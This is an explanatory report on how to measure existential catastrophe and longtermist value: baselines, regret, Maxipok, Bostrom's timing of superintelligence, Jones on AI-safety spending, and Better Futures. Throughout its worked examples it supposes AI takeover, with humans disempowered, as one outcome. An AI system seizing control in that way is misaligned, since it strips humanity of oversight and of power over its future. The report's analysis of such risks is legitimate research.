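The probability of extinction hardly changes, assuming most of the risk comes from dangers people can do little about. The probabilities of lock-in and takeover fall much further because they depend more on human decisions.

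Tom originally used the well-governed future, valued at 0.80, as his baseline. That baseline assumes good luck as well as good choices. If he uses 0.70 instead, his estimate of the value lost in the mediocre lock-in falls from 75% to 71%.

Bad news about the world, unlike bad news about people, can still lower this baseline. Suppose researchers discover that AI systems are much harder to control than anyone thought, so that even the best policy leads to takeover half the time. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the optimal policy is worth 0.39 and the mediocre lock-in becomes a 48% loss. But the best policy might then be not to build such systems at all. Whether the baseline falls depends on whether humanity really has that option, which is as much a political question as an engineering one.

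### Regret

The expected-value and optimal-policy readings correspond to two quantities in dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. Let Act(s) be the expected total value from situation s onward under the policy people will actually follow, and let Opt(s) be the expected total value from s onward under the best available policy. Textbooks usually write these as V^π(s) and V*(s), where π is the policy in use.

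Opt can be calculated by working backwards from the end with an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Opt(s) = the maximum, over the available actions a, of [value gained now + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Opt(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and Σ sums over every possible s′. The value of an action is its immediate value plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, assuming people also make the best choices from there. To calculate Act, we replace the best action with the one people will actually take, and Opt(s′) with Act(s′).

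The difference between the two is called regret:

regret(s) = Opt(s) − Act(s)

The term here refers to a gap, not a feeling, though in machine learning it often refers to the sum of such gaps over many rounds of decisions.

The two values can differ, as in a chess position where White is winning but plays so weakly that Black will probably win. Opt is then high and Act is low. If White blunders away the queen, Opt falls too. Each mistake lowers Opt by the difference in value between the best move and the move played, assuming perfect play afterwards. White's regret at the start of the game is the expected total of these reductions.

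In the worked example, humanity's regret is 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37, which is the expected loss of value from all the mistakes people will make. The total shortfall from the best feasible future was 0.67, so people couldn't expect to gain the remaining 0.30 even if they chose perfectly. The comfortable civilisation has a regret of 0.60, and the one with unalterable institutions has a regret of zero, because nothing its people do makes any difference.

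### Greaves's objection

Greaves rejects the optimal-policy reading. She argues that many of the scenarios that worry people, such as permanent global dictatorship, are catastrophes because humanity doesn't follow anything like the best policy in them. If we assume that humanity does follow the best policy, we exclude the scenarios that the definition was supposed to include.

The assumption makes it difficult to measure the harm of a dictatorship. If everyone chooses as well as possible, then either nobody sets up a dictatorship or the dictators govern as well as they can. Greaves adds in a note that the same assumption could also be used to refine a definition based on expected value rather than "potential". Her objection would apply to that version too.

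Some of Ord's examples support her. Convergence Analysis quotes his list of "desired dystopias", which people might bring about because they want them. One is a world where people never recognise some important form of injustice and so continue it. They may be able to stop. If we assume that they follow the best policy, they do stop, and the calculation does not count the catastrophe.

### Two places to make the assumption

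The objection depends on where the assumption of good choices applies. It might apply only to the baseline, or it might also apply to what happens after the event. Greaves doesn't separate these two uses, and the following comparison is an analysis based on the worked example, not a published finding. With extinction set at zero, the two measures are

one-sided loss = (Opt(before) − Act(after)) ÷ Opt(before)

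two-sided loss = (Opt(before) − Opt(after)) ÷ Opt(before)

Both measures start from what humanity could have achieved. The one-sided measure compares this with what will probably happen after the event, and the two-sided measure compares it with what humanity could still achieve.

For the mediocre lock-in, Act(after) is 0.20, as before. Opt(after) depends on the best future the rulers could produce if they wanted to. Suppose that future is worth 0.60, which is less than the well-governed future because some mistakes are now permanent. After an AI takeover, humans no longer control anything important, so the future is worth 0.04 however well they choose.

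| Event | One-sided loss | Two-sided loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre human lock-in | 71% | 14% |
| AI takeover | 94% | 94% |
| Extinction | 100% | 100% |
| An uneventful day | 53% | 0% |

Greaves's objection clearly applies to the two-sided measure. The calculation assumes that the people in charge after the lock-in will use their power well, although the reason for fearing the lock-in was that they wouldn't. It makes no such assumption about the AI systems, so the lock-in becomes a minor loss while takeover remains a disaster. A researcher who used this measure could conclude that AI takeover is far worse than human tyranny, even though the assumption produced most of the difference.

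The one-sided measure avoids the objection, since it describes the lock-in as it would probably turn out. Its weakness appears in the last row of the table, where an uneventful day leaves the value of the default course at 0.33. The measure still counts every mistake that people were already going to make as part of that day's loss, so the loss is (0.70 − 0.33) ÷ 0.70, or 53%, which is above the lower threshold for an existential catastrophe.

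The same thing happens with real disasters, though less obviously. The mediocre lock-in is 0.50 below the optimal-policy baseline, but 0.37 of that is regret that existed before the lock-in, and only 0.13 is the fall in expected value when it happens. For AI takeover, the total is 0.66, which is the same 0.37 plus a fall of 0.29. So the one-sided figures of 71% and 94% measure how far an outcome falls short of what was achievable, not how much difference the event makes.

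Falling short of the optimal policy may not be enough for a catastrophe. A future worth 0.30 could contain enormous numbers of happy people, and it is only 9% below the default course, though 57% below the optimal policy. Many people would find it odd to say that such a future follows an existential catastrophe. Ord acknowledges that this may seem strange, and compares it with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the choice may lock in terrible long-term results. His comparison is convincing when the loss really is locked in. It gives much less support to the one-sided measure, under which the loss is the same when an educated child never uses the education.

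The two-sided measure handles some cases better than either of the alternatives. It gives zero for the uneventful day. It also works well for the gradual slide into AI takeover described earlier, in which no single step counted as an existential catastrophe. If the early steps are bad decisions that people could still reverse without losing any value, Opt stays at 0.70 until the takeover, which loses 94% all at once. The catastrophe therefore happens when people can no longer avoid it. This fits Ord's treatment of climate change, which dates the catastrophe to the point of no return rather than to when people later suffer the effects.

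### Who counts as humanity, and from when

The 14% loss for the lock-in follows from counting the rulers as part of humanity. It is hard to see how a definition of humanity could exclude them. Greaves defines it broadly, as intelligent and sentient life from Earth, which includes dictators.

"Humanity" here seems to include sentient AI systems as well. If it does, the optimal policy covers their choices too, and an AI takeover might turn out as well as a human one. If the AI systems could choose to produce a future worth 0.60, the two-sided loss from takeover would be 14%, the same as for the lock-in. The contrast between the takeover and the lock-in depends on counting human rulers, but not AI rulers, as part of humanity.

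Mogensen discusses other ways to decide who counts. People who want to conserve humanity because it already exists and is valuable will naturally look for mental and physical similarity to people alive today. By that standard, dictators count and most AI systems probably don't. People who care more about the values that govern the future might instead ask whether we could endorse the changes that lead from us to our successors. Mogensen doesn't apply this test to dictators, but a regime that seizes power and imposes its values by force seems to fail it, while AI systems that people had willingly put in charge might pass. The choice of definition can therefore determine whether the assumption of good choices favors a takeover by dictators or one by AI.

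The result also depends on when the optimal policy begins. If it begins the day after the lock-in, the rulers can still reform their institutions and reach 0.60. Now suppose the rulers soon set up AI systems to enforce the existing rules and give nobody, including themselves, the power to change those rules. If the optimal policy begins only after that, the highest value anyone can reach is 0.20.

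We could also assume that only the subjects follow the optimal policy, while the rulers behave as expected. Suppose that the best possible resistance, starting the day after the lock-in, has a 5% chance of replacing the regime with the well-governed future. The expected value is then 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.23.

| Who follows the best policy | When it begins | Value after the lock-in | Loss from 0.70 |
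|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers and subjects | The day after | 0.60 | 14% |
| Rulers and subjects | Once nobody can change the rules | 0.20 | 71% |
| Subjects only | The day after | 0.23 | 67% |
| Subjects only | Once nobody can change the rules | 0.20 | 71% |

The four rows describe the same regime. In the second row, including the rulers makes no difference, because by then they are as powerless as everyone else. The 14% figure therefore applies only while the rulers still have a choice. During that time, the regime may already be permanent from its subjects' point of view, though one could reasonably deny that it is a lock-in, since the rulers could still undo it.

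If the optimal policy instead starts before the lock-in, the assumption excludes nearly all the ways a lock-in could happen. The few that remain are honest mistakes, or cases where people accepted permanent institutions to avoid something worse, such as a war that could have killed everyone. An estimate based on these cases would be of little use for judging a regime that ambitious people set up for their own benefit.

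The 0.70 baseline is also slightly inconsistent. It includes a 5% chance of the mediocre lock-in, valued at 0.20. If the optimal policy continues after the lock-in and the rulers can still choose, that outcome should be worth 0.60. Correcting this raises the baseline to 0.72 and the two-sided loss from the lock-in from 14% to 17%. The correction would matter more if lock-in were likely even under the best policy.

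### Treating the rulers as part of the environment

One way to repair the two-sided measure is to treat the rulers as something that humanity has to cope with but doesn't control. Only the subjects then follow the optimal policy. The two-sided loss from the lock-in becomes 67% instead of 14%, and the dictatorship that Greaves wanted to include counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. The calculation already treats the AI systems this way after a takeover, so the two cases become easier to compare.

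To be consistent, though, we also have to treat the same people as part of the environment before the lock-in. The original baseline assumes that would-be dictators, like everyone else, choose well, which mostly means not trying to seize power. If they instead behave as expected, everyone else's best efforts will sometimes fail to stop them. Suppose this raises the probability of lock-in under the optimal policy from 5% to 20% and lowers that of the well-governed future from 86% to 71%. The baseline then falls from 0.70 to 0.61, and the lock-in becomes a 62% loss, while takeover remains a 93% loss.

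The repair still works after that correction, but we have to decide whom else to exclude from "humanity" and treat as part of the environment. A dictator needs officials to run the surveillance, soldiers to follow orders and perhaps voters to win the first election. If the officials refused, the regime might collapse, so we have to choose between assuming that they refuse, because that would be best, and assuming that they obey, because officials usually do. Each group we treat as part of the environment brings the baseline closer to the default course. If we treat everyone this way, nobody is left to follow the optimal policy, and the baseline is 0.33, the figure Ines started with.

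Some lock-ins have no separate rulers who could be counted as part of the environment instead of humanity. For example, the society that never recognises an injustice might be a democracy in which almost everyone benefits from that injustice. If its citizens count as humanity, the two-sided measure shows little or no loss, because it is calculated on the assumption that they will put things right. If they count as part of the environment, only the victims are left to choose well, and they may be powerless or not human.

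## Measuring against a particular decision

Nobody chooses on behalf of the whole of humanity. A foundation, a government or an AI company controls a small part of what people do and has to take everyone else's behaviour as it finds it. Such a decision-maker can use as its baseline the future that would follow if it wasted the resources it controls. An action's effect is then

effect of x = Act(after x) − Act(after b)

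where x is the action, b is wasting the resources, and Act, as before, is the expected value of the future given what people will actually do. This assumes neither that other people choose well nor that they ignore what the decision-maker does.

The default course is a slightly different baseline, because it already includes a prediction of what the decision-maker will do. Suppose everyone expects a foundation to pay for research that makes AI takeover less likely. The default course then includes that research, so paying for it changes almost nothing relative to that baseline, even though it might do a great deal of good compared with wasting the money.

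### Two ways for an action to matter

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi use this baseline to divide an action's effect into two parts. They write P for the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if it does. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0, the expected value after action x is P_x × K_x, and so

effect of x = P_x K_x − P_b K_b

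Now add and subtract P_x K_b, which is what the future would be worth if the action changed the chance of catastrophe and nothing else:

effect of x = (P_x K_b − P_b K_b) + (P_x K_x − P_x K_b)
= (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the left-hand term the existential impact, since it comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The right-hand term is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

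An action that changes both P and K also produces an interaction, because improving the future adds more expected value when humanity is more likely to reach it. Suppose P rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and K from 0.4 to 0.5. Expected value rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The formula gives an existential impact of 0.04 and a trajectory impact of 0.06, although the improvement in K would have added only 0.05 by itself. The extra 0.01 is the interaction, (P_x − P_b)(K_x − K_b), which the formula includes entirely in the trajectory term. One could equally write the effect as (P_x − P_b)K_x + P_b(K_x − K_b), which moves the interaction to the existential term and makes each impact 0.05, with the same total of 0.10.

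The value of 0 for catastrophe matters more. On Ines's baseline and the 50% threshold, AI takeover and extinction are the catastrophes in the worked example, so P_b is 0.70 and K_b is about 0.457. Their product is 0.32, but the default course is worth 0.33. The missing 0.01 is the contribution of AI takeover, whose value is 0.04 rather than 0. If a project made takeover less bad, so that it left a future worth 0.08, it would add another 0.01 to expected value, and the formula would record no effect at all. To include such projects, we can write Z for the expected value after a catastrophe:

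effect of x = (P_x − P_b)(K_b − Z_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(Z_x − Z_b)

How an action's effect divides between existential and trajectory impact also depends on which outcomes count as catastrophes. For example, a project that moves one percentage point of probability from the mediocre human lock-in to the well-governed future adds 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.006 in expected value. Ines doesn't count the lock-in as an existential catastrophe, so she classifies the whole effect as trajectory impact. Tom does, so he classifies it all as existential impact, and the original formula gives him 0.008 because it sets the lock-in's value to 0.

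MacAskill used a different division in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*. He treated the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration, so people could improve the future by helping civilisation survive or by raising the average. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would count as raising the average, however terrible the dictatorship would have been. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord measured actions without using a category of catastrophe. He plotted humanity's value at each moment as a curve and measured an action by the area between the original curve and the altered one.

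Choosing between two actions requires none of these divisions. Even the baseline b cancels, since (EV_x − EV_b) − (EV_y − EV_b) is just EV_x − EV_y. The baseline matters again when someone reports a ratio. If x adds 10 units of value and y adds 8, y adds 80% as much as x. Measured from a baseline that is 10 units worse, they add 20 and 18, so y adds 90% as much.

### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi use their split to criticise Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which tells people pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the formula, this means making P as high as possible and leaving K alone.

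In their counterexample, "Strong World Government", small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

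If K_b is 1, the expected value without the world government is 0.99, because P is 0.99. With the world government, P is 1 and K is 0.95, so the expected value is 0.95.

| Part of the effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 − 0.99 | −0.04 |

The world government lowers the future's expected value by about 4%, yet anyone who follows Maxipok has to support it. A 5% reduction is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the probability of an OK outcome.

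The world government would be worth having if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. It might also be worth having if the 1% risk came back every century, because humanity's chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99^6, or about 94%, which is already below 95%. MacAskill and Assadi assume the risk exists only this century, but real governments rarely know whether a danger will pass.

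One case like this shows that raising P can make the future worse. To show that this matters in practice, MacAskill and Assadi state Maxipok more precisely. In their version, when a decision is among those with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. For illustration, they set "near-best" at 90% of the maximum possible impact and "close to near-best" at 88%. They argue that the principle would hold if futures fell into two clusters, one very good and one nearly worthless, but they doubt that futures do. They think people should instead work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%, whether or not a catastrophe is at stake.

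### Replies on behalf of the rule

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok false because he regards it as a heuristic, which can't be true or false. Every heuristic sometimes gives the wrong answer, so he thinks one should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the other heuristics people might adopt. He distinguishes Maxipok from "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should use the rule as a guiding principle. He thinks that claim can be false, and has argued against it.

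Cotton-Barratt also thinks that the precise version is much stronger than anything he would have accepted when he broadly supported Maxipok, and he doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it either. The precise version concerns whether certain excellent actions exist. Before giving up a rule of thumb, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance for finding better actions, and an argument that people who followed it would do better on average. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi suggest some alternatives but don't argue that pursuing them beats following Maxipok.

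His objection is fair, because Strong World Government shows that the rule can fail but not how often. But the reply does not affect the split itself, and a government that already has estimates of 1% and 5% has no reason to use a rule of thumb that ignores one of them.

Cotton-Barratt supports the heuristic with a weaker empirical claim. He suspects that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave a future less than 10% as good as one without any lock-in. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. He allows exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The mediocre lock-in in the worked example would be another, since it is worth a quarter as much as the well-governed future.

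Another participant in the forum discussion thinks rival powers could coordinate more easily on Maxipok than on a richer goal. China, Russia and the United States might all agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This political argument could justify promoting the rule even to people who know that it is incomplete.

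A more basic objection, from a reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, is that the rule assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people would reduce the risk from AI by stopping or slowing its development, while others would keep developing it, hoping to make it safe before someone worse builds it.

### Building AI now, later or never

Whether building advanced AI now loses value depends on what people would do instead. Suppose building it now leads to the default course in the worked example, worth 0.33. Suppose also that a permanent ban would lead to a future worth 0.25, because people would never gain the benefits of AI and would still face other dangers. Finally, suppose a delay of some years would change the probabilities to 45% for the well-governed future, 35% for the mediocre lock-in, 12.5% for AI takeover and 7.5% for extinction. The probability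 of extinction rises because there is more time for the other dangers to cause it. The expected value after the delay is 0.435.

| Baseline | Value | Building AI now | Mediocre human lock-in | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0.25 | Gain of 32% | Loss of 20% | Loss of 84% |
| Build now | 0.33 | No change | Loss of 39% | Loss of 88% |
| Build later | 0.435 | Loss of 24% | Loss of 54% | Loss of 91% |

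Depending on the alternative used for comparison, a company could truthfully say that building AI now makes the future 32% better, or a critic that it makes the future 24% worse. The mediocre lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold only if the alternative was to wait.

"Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom 2003) examines what is lost by waiting. For someone who counts all possible future people, delay loses a lot of value because resources that could support good lives go unused. But the future is so large that even a long delay loses only a tiny share of its value. At Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year, a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million. A reduction in extinction risk of one in a million would preserve about fifty times as much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom summarizes the earlier result as showing that even very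 long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

The 2026 paper instead considers only people already alive, and leaves future generations for later work. For existing people, going without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, isn't safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

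His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

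(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This is the point at which life expectancy breaks even, not a level of risk that Bostrom recommends accepting. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Comparing launching now with launching later gives much lower figures. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is 20% today and would fall to 10% after ten years of safety research. Launching now gives existing people an average of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. If they wait, about 22% of them die in the meantime at current death rates. The average falls to about 990 years, including the years lived while waiting, so launching now is better for existing people. Someone who counts all future generations would prefer to wait, because waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 80%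 to about 89%, assuming other threats to humanity's survival add up to 1% over the decade.

In a model by Binder (2021), cited by Bostrom, the best time to launch AI is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. In one example, the chance of a safe launch starts at 80% and rises by one percentage point a year, a proportional gain of 1.25%. Someone concerned with the whole future should wait, because this gain is well above a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. An average person concerned only with their own survival should not wait, because a life expectancy of 40 years implies a 2.5% yearly risk of death. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors should be willing to take larger ones.

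When Bostrom extends his model to discount future years by 3% a year, or to give each extra year of life less value than the one before, longer delays become worthwhile. In most versions, the best delay is still no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He also expects safety research to speed up once a capable system exists, because researchers can test the real system instead of its predecessors. In many scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. If people expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting fifty years could make sense, since most of them would live to see the launch.

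In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusion favours speed only for someone who gives no weight to future generations. The paper can't show that an early launch is best overall, because it leaves out almost all the value that the loss formula measures.

The figure of 0.435 for building later applies only if the pause works, and no one can simply choose a launch date. Bostrom warns that a pause might push development into secret programmes or less cooperative states, require a powerful enforcement apparatus, or become a permanent ban. A government deciding whether to call for a pause should therefore use the expected value of attempting one, including the chance that it fails or backfires.

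### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes that people will build AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer.

His benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He argues that the comparison makes large sums plausible, without claiming that the response to Covid was the right size.

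In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending x lowers it to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove and α measures how effective the money is. People should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival it could buy. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, this gives

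s ÷ (1 − s) = (percentage fall in risk per 1% more spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

Jones puts cautious numbers into this equation (0.01 for the response to spending, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life) and gets 1.8%. His main calculation assumes that money can remove half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Here Jones gives no weight to future generations. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

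Since nobody knows the right inputs, he ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In the main set, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%.

| Simulations | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where at least 1% is best | Runs where zero is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on future generations | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Modest weight on future generations | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
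| No weight on them, initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in about two thirds of the main simulations. That share depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that such spending is right. The least certain input is how much spending reduces the risk, and pandemics are little help in estimating it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his main calculation, or if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount would be zero.

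In this model, spending raises the probability of survival but doesn't change the value of life afterwards. Its benefit is therefore entirely what MacAskill and Assadi call existential impact, and making a mediocre lock-in less likely would add no benefit.

In a 2024 paper on the decision to build AI, Jones found that people could reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced mortality. This is compatible with his other result, because a risk can be worth taking even if it is also worth spending a great deal to reduce it.

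### Switching an AI on or off

A developer with a finished system has a narrower choice. In "Non-Obstruction" (2020), the AI researcher Alex Turner compares what people would achieve with an AI switched on and with it switched off, given the policies they would actually follow in each case. In this report's notation, the comparison is between Act(on) and Act(off).

Suppose people could reach a future worth 0.70 if they used an AI as well as possible, but in practice would let a small group use it to seize power, leaving a future worth 0.20. Without the AI, they would reach a future worth 0.33. We should switch it on if we assume people will make the best possible choices, but given what they would actually do, switching it on would lose 39% of the value the future would have without it.

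Developers can also repeat the comparison for different goals. If an AI enforced the laws of one religion, believers might achieve more of what they want with it on, and everyone else much less. A developer who checked only the believers' goals would approve the system, while one who required that nobody's goals suffer would reject it. The stricter test is useful when developers are unsure what people want or will come to want, though it may rule out systems that most people have good reason to welcome.

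The off state needs to be defined as carefully as the on state. If a company switches its system off and a competitor launches a similar one a month later, Act(off) is nearly the same as Act(on), and the company can say that its system does almost no harm. Every company in the industry might be able to say the same, even if the future would be much better with all of their systems switched off.

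## How good a future under human control would be

Any estimate that uses the default course as its baseline depends on how good the future would be if humans kept control. In the worked example, humans have a 70% chance of keeping control, and those futures have an average value of (0.24 + 0.08) ÷ 0.70, or about 0.46. If H stands for this average, the default course is worth 0.70 × H, plus the 0.01 that AI takeover contributes. The table below varies H and holds everything else fixed.

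| H | Default course | Loss if AI takeover happens | Shortfall of human-controlled futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.14 |
| 0.46 | 0.33 | 88% | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 73% | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 11% | 0.67 |

The last column is the gap between H and the best feasible future, multiplied by the 70% chance that humans keep control. Some of that gap comes from bad luck, but much of it comes from human error. As H falls, the loss from error grows and the loss from takeover shrinks, because takeover then replaces futures that would not have been very good.

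### Surviving and Flourishing

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill splits the value of the future into two quantities. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. These are the same as P and K in the formula for existential and trajectory impact, and multiplying them gives roughly the expected value of the future.

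Humanity can fail to survive in this sense without dying out. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts any near-term event that locks in a future worth almost nothing as a failure to survive, such as a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves people alive but disempowered. Locking in a human tyranny worth almost nothing would count too. Flourishing can therefore be higher than H, because H includes the worst human-controlled futures. The two are equal in the worked example because neither of its human-controlled outcomes has a value close to zero.

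MacAskill illustrates the model with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which makes the future worth 8% as much as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Increasing Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

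The 80% and 10% aren't measurements, only round numbers close to MacAskill's own views, and the ratio between the two gains is very sensitive to them. If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the ratio is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

With 99% and 1% it is 9,801. With the 70% and 46% of the worked example it is only 2.8.

*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) calls the product a simplified model. One simplification is to treat worlds rescued from catastrophe as average. A world that needs rescuing is more likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse. If rescued worlds were worth 5% instead of 10%, ending the risk would gain 1% instead of 2%.

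The 72% is also more than people could expect to gain by choosing well. In the worked example, human-controlled futures average 0.46 by default and 0.77 under the optimal human policy. Raising the average to 0.77 would add 0.22 to expected value, while perfecting these futures would add 0.38. MacAskill says Flourishing may be harder to improve than Surviving, so he claims only that the two are roughly comparable in priority.

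### Why the target may be narrow

MacAskill's low figure for Flourishing starts from the argument of *No Easy Eutopia*. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what fraction of surviving futures would be mostly-great, weighting each by its likelihood "assuming no serious, coordinated efforts to promote the overall best outcomes". This assumption is itself a baseline of human policy, in which people still trade, vote and campaign for causes but try no harder than they do today to find out what would be best and bring it about. The default course and the optimal policy may both include more effort, so both may lead to much better futures than the ones Moorhouse and MacAskill consider.

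A future could go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing, as past societies did when they accepted slavery or the subjugation of women. The free and happy people of the common-sense utopia might own vast numbers of digital minds, much as people own software now, and those minds may live far worse than they could. But if digital minds had full voting rights, they could multiply fast enough to outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

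Population ethics is just as difficult. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so a small population of very happy people would miss most of the value that the same resources could produce. A "critical-level" view counts only welfare above some positive threshold and subtracts any shortfall, which means that an enormous population of mildly happy people could be worse than no people.

People will also have to divide up space. If whoever arrives first can keep a galaxy, a few groups may end up with nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share, much of it may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, but on other views that would lose almost all the possible value. On most of these questions, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no safe option that every reasonable moral view would accept.

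Some researchers suggest that the value of the future may behave like a product of many factors, so that one serious mistake ruins the whole. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. In a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. That is about 5% of the value of the best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64.

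Much of that result comes from the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and space. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be about 17% as good as the best feasible one.

The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* correctly objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative value. The model therefore leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. The post also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be around 10^−20 as good as a near-best one. That figure is about right for a typical future but much too low for the average. With 200 independent factors, the median future is about 10^−21 as good as the one at the 99.99th percentile.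 The average is higher than the 99.99th percentile, because nearly all of it comes from the best 0.01% of futures.

### Bounded and unbounded value

How easily people could reach a near-best future also depends on how value grows with resources. On an unbounded view that is linear in resources, such as total utilitarianism, using twice as many galaxies equally well is twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. People would also have to put the galaxies to nearly the best use, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most uses to fall far short of that. They call a view like this "fussy" because it counts very few likely futures as close to the best.

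A bounded view, which sets an upper limit on value, makes a good future easier to reach only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so a good future is about as hard to reach as on a linear view.

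Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose one star system full of happy people is worth 0.5, halfway to an upper limit of 1, and one full of misery is worth −0.5, halfway to a lower limit of −1. A civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems within reach, with misery in just one of them. If we apply the limits to good and bad separately, the happiness scores almost 1 and the misery −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5 and the future isn't mostly-great.

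If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable star system barely matters and the future scores almost 1. This easygoing version has the odd consequence that if a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equal misery cancel out, adding a single common-sense utopia makes the whole future mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views are fussy, partly because easygoing ones have consequences like this.

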